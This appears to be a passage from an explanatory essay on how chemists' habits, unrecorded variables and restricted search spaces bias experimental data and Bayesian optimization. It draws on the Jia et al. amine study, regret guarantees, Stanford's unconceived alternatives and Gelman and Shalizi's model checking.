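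A system can also run the right experiment but fail to record the variable that would reveal the finding. *Using automated serendipity to discover how trace water promotes and inhibits lead…* (2021) analyses 8,470 attempts by a robot to grow crystals over 20 months. The success rate varied with the humidity of the surrounding air, so the researchers ran another 1,296 experiments in which they deliberately added small amounts of water. They could follow this up only because they knew the humidity. Suppose crystals form 80 percent of the time on humid days and 20 percent on dry days, and half of all days are humid. Without humidity in the record, the data would show only a 50 percent success rate, and running more reactions wouldn't reveal the difference.

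### Chemists' habits as a prior

The best-measured case of missing tests comes from chemistry. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (2019), Jia, Lynch and colleagues studied crystals that chemists make by heating metal compounds in water with an amine, an organic molecule that contains nitrogen. Different amines give crystals with different structures, so chemists looking for new materials have good reason to try many amines.

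Chemists have mostly stuck to familiar choices. A public database held 5,010 structures containing 415 different amines, and 70 of those amines (17 percent) appeared in 79 percent of the structures. Unpublished notebooks from three students also showed little variety, with almost all of their 557 reactions over three years run at pH 8, the value in a published recipe.

The researchers tested whether popular amines simply work better. They chose 55 amines that were easy to buy and similar in price, of which 27 were popular and 28 were rare in the database or absent from it. For each amine, a computer drew ten recipes with a random pH and a random amount of amine. The students who ran the 548 resulting experiments and scored the crystals didn't know which amines were popular.

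At least one recipe produced a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63 percent) and 21 of the 28 others (75 percent). The groups are so small that this difference could easily be chance, and the popular amines could still have a true advantage of about 12 percentage points. Even that seems too little to explain why chemists use them so much more.

The pattern fits a "rich get richer" process, in which chemists choose what others have already published, though Jia and colleagues don't settle on a psychological cause. Such a process can make one amine much more popular than another even when the two are equally good. Suppose two equally good amines start with one paper each, and every new chemist picks one with a probability equal to its share of the papers so far. In the long run, the first amine's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so half the time one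 of the two ends up with more than three quarters of the papers.

Each chemist may be acting sensibly, because following the crowd is useful when the benefit is uncertain and the risk is high. *Confessions of an Irrational Chemist*, a blog post about the study, compares the habit to eating at a chain restaurant, which is reliably passable. But the habit makes the chemists' combined record less useful to the people and machine-learning models that later learn from it.

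To measure that harm, Jia and colleagues trained models to predict whether a recipe would produce a good crystal. One training set contained reactions that chemists had chosen, and the other contained random ones. Both covered the same 37 amines, so they differed only in the reaction conditions. They then tested the models on 110 new random recipes for 11 other amines, and 41 of those recipes had succeeded.

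| | Chemists' choices | Random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Training reactions | 467 | 370 |
| Accuracy | 69% | 79% |
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Successful recipes that the model predicted | 46% | 85% |
| Amines for which it found a working recipe, of 7 possible | 5 | 7 |

The two models disagreed on 23 test recipes. In every case the model trained on chemists' choices predicted failure, and 16 of those recipes worked. A laboratory that followed this model would have skipped all 16 and never learned that they worked.

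The narrow range of conditions the chemists chose also hid the influence of six features of the amines, including whether the molecule contains rings. When the researchers withheld these features, the random-data model's predictions got worse, but the human-data model's didn't. Both datasets contained the same amines, so the difference came from the range of conditions.

### How much the chemistry study shows

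The ten-point gap in accuracy depends on the choice of classifier. Jia and colleagues tried seven and compared the best one for each training set. When both training sets were used with the same classifier, which bases each prediction on the two most similar known reactions, the accuracies were 69 and 71 percent. Random data gave higher accuracy with four of the seven classifiers and a higher AUC with six. Predicting failure every time would have been 63 percent accurate. The random reactions were probably more informative, but the ten-point gap makes their advantage look more certain than it is.

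The test also favoured the random-data model, because the test recipes were random in the same way as its training recipes. Such a test is fair if the goal is to succeed across a wide range of conditions. A chemist who wants predictions for the recipes that colleagues usually run might get a different result.

In a follow-up, the researchers generated 10,000 random recipes for each of the 11 test amines and looked for recipes that only one model predicted would succeed. For two amines, both models had such recipes, and the researchers ran ten per model for each amine. The human-data model did slightly better, with 16 successes out of 20, compared with 12 out of 20 for the random-data model. For six other amines, only the random-data model had such recipes. The researchers ran 60 of these, and 26 (43 percent) worked, including at least one for each amine. That success rate is not much above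 the 37 percent for the random test recipes. The recipes that only the human-data model predicted would succeed mostly worked when tested, but they covered far fewer amines.

All the experiments were on one family of crystals, vanadium borates, while the database covered many metals, so some amines may be popular because they work well with other metals. The random recipes also stayed fairly close to habit. The temperature was always 90 degrees, and the pH could range from 1 to about 8.5 but was most likely to be near the published value of 8. Connor Coley, a chemist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Chemistry World that the researchers had arguably traded one bias for another, since they still had to choose the distribution. Lee Cronin of the University of Glasgow doubted that the result would apply to less continuous problems, such as finding new types of reaction.

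There seems to be no direct replication of Jia and colleagues' study, but related work points the same way. According to a later report in Chemistry World, another team added made-up failures to a reaction dataset by giving random combinations of reagents a yield of zero, and its model's predictions improved. Deliberate errors in the yields did little damage. *Survey on Recent Progress of AI for Chemistry* (2025) describes a project in which a robot recreated failed attempts to make a porous material. With those failures in the data, the researchers found the best conditions anyone had reported. Both cases concern missing failures, which are only part of what Jia and colleagues studied. Their human-chosen training set included failures, and the model trained on it still did worse.

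### Why no-harm guarantees don't cover narrowing

The proofs behind the no-harm guarantees measure loss against the best setting in X, the search space that people have defined. The full shortfall has two parts:

$$f_{\text{anywhere}} - f_{\text{found}} = \Big(f_{\text{anywhere}} - \max_{x \in X} f(x)\Big) + \Big(\max_{x \in X} f(x) - f_{\text{found}}\Big)$$

Here f_anywhere is the best result any setting could give, inside or outside X. The guarantee limits only the second part. Suppose the best mixture of four listed solvents has a conductivity of 12, while adding a fifth solvent would raise it to 20. A program that reaches 12 has zero loss as the proof defines it, but is 8 short of what was possible.

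Whether an expert's statement can exclude settings from the search depends on where someone enters it. In HAPBO, the method by Giroux and colleagues, no belief can remove a setting, but users can set hard limits when they define the search space, before the program processes any belief. If a chemist's "nothing useful happens above 60 degrees" goes in as a belief, the program can still try higher temperatures. If a user makes 60 degrees the top of the temperature range, the program can't test anything hotter, so its results can't show that the chemist was wrong.

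The proofs also assume that the true function belongs to a certain class, usually one of fairly smooth functions. As a simplified example, suppose a program assumes that a loaf's score changes by at most one point per degree. Loaves baked at 200 and 210 degrees both scored 3, and the best loaf so far scored 10. Under that assumption, a loaf baked at 205 degrees could score at most 8, so the program skips that temperature. It will miss a sharp peak at 205 even though 205 is in the search space.

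Without this assumption or a similar one, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per trial will shrink to zero, as *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2019) explains. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, worked out what happens when the assumption is slightly wrong. If the true function differs from the nearest permitted one by up to ε, then in general the total loss over T trials has to grow in proportion to εT, so the average loss per trial doesn't shrink to zero however long the search runs.

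Bogunovic and Krause also give algorithms that keep this loss about as small as possible, one of which works without being given ε. With many common surrogates, a user can make ε as small as desired by allowing more complicated functions. But their limit on the loss rises with the complexity allowed, which weakens the guarantee.

A guarantee that an expert's prior does no harm can also be relative to a poor baseline. The fusion search method of Luna Gutierrez and colleagues fades out the expert's preferences until the program relies only on its surrogate, which has learned from related tasks. If the surrogate learned from those tasks to ignore a region, the program ends up ignoring it with or without an expert, and the guarantee still holds.

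Finally, each guarantee concerns a single score. A battery chemist's program that scores mixtures by conductivity might test one that conducts poorly but still works at −40 degrees. It would record a bad result and move on, and the missed discovery would not count as a loss because the score doesn't measure performance in the cold.

### Theories that nobody has thought of

A prior can leave out a possibility because nobody has thought of it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that this has happened repeatedly in science. As mechanics moved from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then Newton's, then today's, the evidence available at each stage also supported the next theory, which nobody had conceived yet. Stanford thinks this is typical of science and concludes that present theories probably have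 unimagined rivals that fit the evidence equally well.

Many philosophers are unconvinced by Stanford's argument. Philip Kitcher replies that critics should produce a rival explanation before asking anyone to doubt the current one. Others object that science as a whole may think of an alternative even when individual scientists don't. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, rejects two replies to that objection and argues that Stanford has no evidence that today's theories probably have rivals that no one has thought of.

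The objection is less reassuring for a machine-learning system. Science as a whole includes people who disagree, and new people keep joining. A system usually gets its hypotheses from one language model or one panel of experts, so it is more like an individual scientist, and the critics accept that individual scientists fail to imagine some hypotheses. A hypothesis the panel never thought of gets zero prior probability, even though nobody decided to exclude it.

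### Checking a model against data it was not built to fit

People can sometimes discover that all their hypotheses are wrong before they have a better one. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that Bayes' rule cannot reveal this, because it only moves probability among the possibilities already listed. In their experience as statisticians, the true explanation is practically never on the list. They recommend treating the prior and the likelihood together as one set of assumptions and testing whether it could have produced the data.

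In a *posterior predictive check*, the analyst fits the model to the data y, then uses it to simulate new datasets of the same size, y^rep:

$$p(y^{\text{rep}} \mid y) = \int p(y^{\text{rep}} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid y)\, d\theta$$

If the real data look unlike the simulated data, something in the model is wrong. Tom's model would have failed this check badly, because after 1,200 successes in 2,000 trials, datasets of the same size simulated from his posterior would contain only about 998 successes, give or take 22.

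The result of the check depends on which feature of the data the analyst compares with the model's predictions. Suppose the crystal laboratory runs ten reactions a day and ignores humidity, with eight successes on a typical humid day and two on a typical dry one. A model with a single success rate of 50 percent will match the overall number of successes. But it predicts a standard deviation of about 1.6 successes per day, while the real figure is about 3.3. The difference would show that something changes from day to day, though it wouldn't identify humidity as the cause. The analyst can find this difference only if the laboratory recorded the dates and someone thinks to compare days.

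Gelman and Shalizi describe a study in which Gelman and other researchers modelled how income affects voting in the 50 American states. Their first model let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the data against the model showed a poor fit, so the researchers let the effect vary by state. They found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The first model had ruled out this difference by assuming a single effect, and more survey responses would only have made its estimate of that effect more precise.

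They also suggest comparing the model with data that played no part in fitting it. This helps only if the new data cover different conditions. A model fitted to reactions at pH 8 could pass every check on further reactions at pH 8 and still be wrong about pH 3. Model checking can expose missing support, and sometimes missing records, but it can't make up for tests nobody ran.

### What the remedies cost

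A laboratory can get results from neglected regions by reserving a share of its trials for random choices. Jia and colleagues suggest listing all the options, choosing distributions that leave out only what is impossible, unsafe or too expensive, and drawing from them at random. In theory, this needn't slow a search much. Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2023) proved in *Random Exploration in Bayesian Optimization* that random sampling can learn a function at the best possible rate, within a given search space and class of functions.

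Random trials are harder to justify when the budget is small. Suppose the interesting region covers 5 percent of the search space. If a laboratory makes 10 of its 100 trials random, it has about a 40 percent chance of hitting the region. If it can run only 15 trials and makes one of them random, the chance is 5 percent, and that trial uses a fifteenth of the budget. Adding more settings can lower the chance further, since a region that spans half the range of each of five settings fills only 3 percent of the space. Random trials are easiest to justify where each test takes almost no time or money, as in AlphaGo Zero's games of Go.

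Joshua Schrier and Alexander Norquist, who led the chemistry study, write in *Rolling the dice again* that they begin new projects by finding the limits within which each variable works. This has a professional drawback, since it is hard to put off perfecting a promising reaction. They consider random choice a better way to sample than relying on people, but not the best way. Chemists, they write, "observe less than we should, write down less than we observe", so their remedy for missing records is software that captures more detail than a notebook, though somebody still has to decide what it measures.

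Random sampling can't reach an option that nobody has listed. A Bayesian might try to cover such options with a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", and give it a prior of, say, 1 percent. But Bayes' rule also requires the probability of the data under this hypothesis. Suppose a program's only other hypothesis is a fair coin, and the data are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for 20 digits. If the catch-all spreads its probability evenly over all strings of 20 digits, it gives this string the same probability as the coin does, about one in a million, and stays at 1 percent. If it gives the alternating string a probability of one in a thousand, it rises to 91 percent, but then somebody must have thought of alternating strings beforehand. Gelman and Shalizi warn that adding a catch-all generally changes the posterior substantially, so an arbitrary choice here can affect all the other conclusions.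 A catch-all might still be useful for alerting people to look for a new hypothesis.

Experts from different backgrounds can add possibilities to the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Helen Longino's view that science is most objective when its participants bring different values and assumptions. If each of five experts has an 80 percent chance of overlooking a possibility, and their oversights are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 33 percent. If they all learned from the same papers, that chance could be close to 80 percent.

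How an analyst combines the experts' priors also matters. A linear pool keeps an outsider's suggestion at a reduced weight, whereas a logarithmic pool would let any one expert veto it, and experts seeking consensus through discussion might drop it. A suggestion that stays in the prior still needs a test. Most of these unusual suggestions will probably fail, so a laboratory that invites outsiders has to set aside trials for them.
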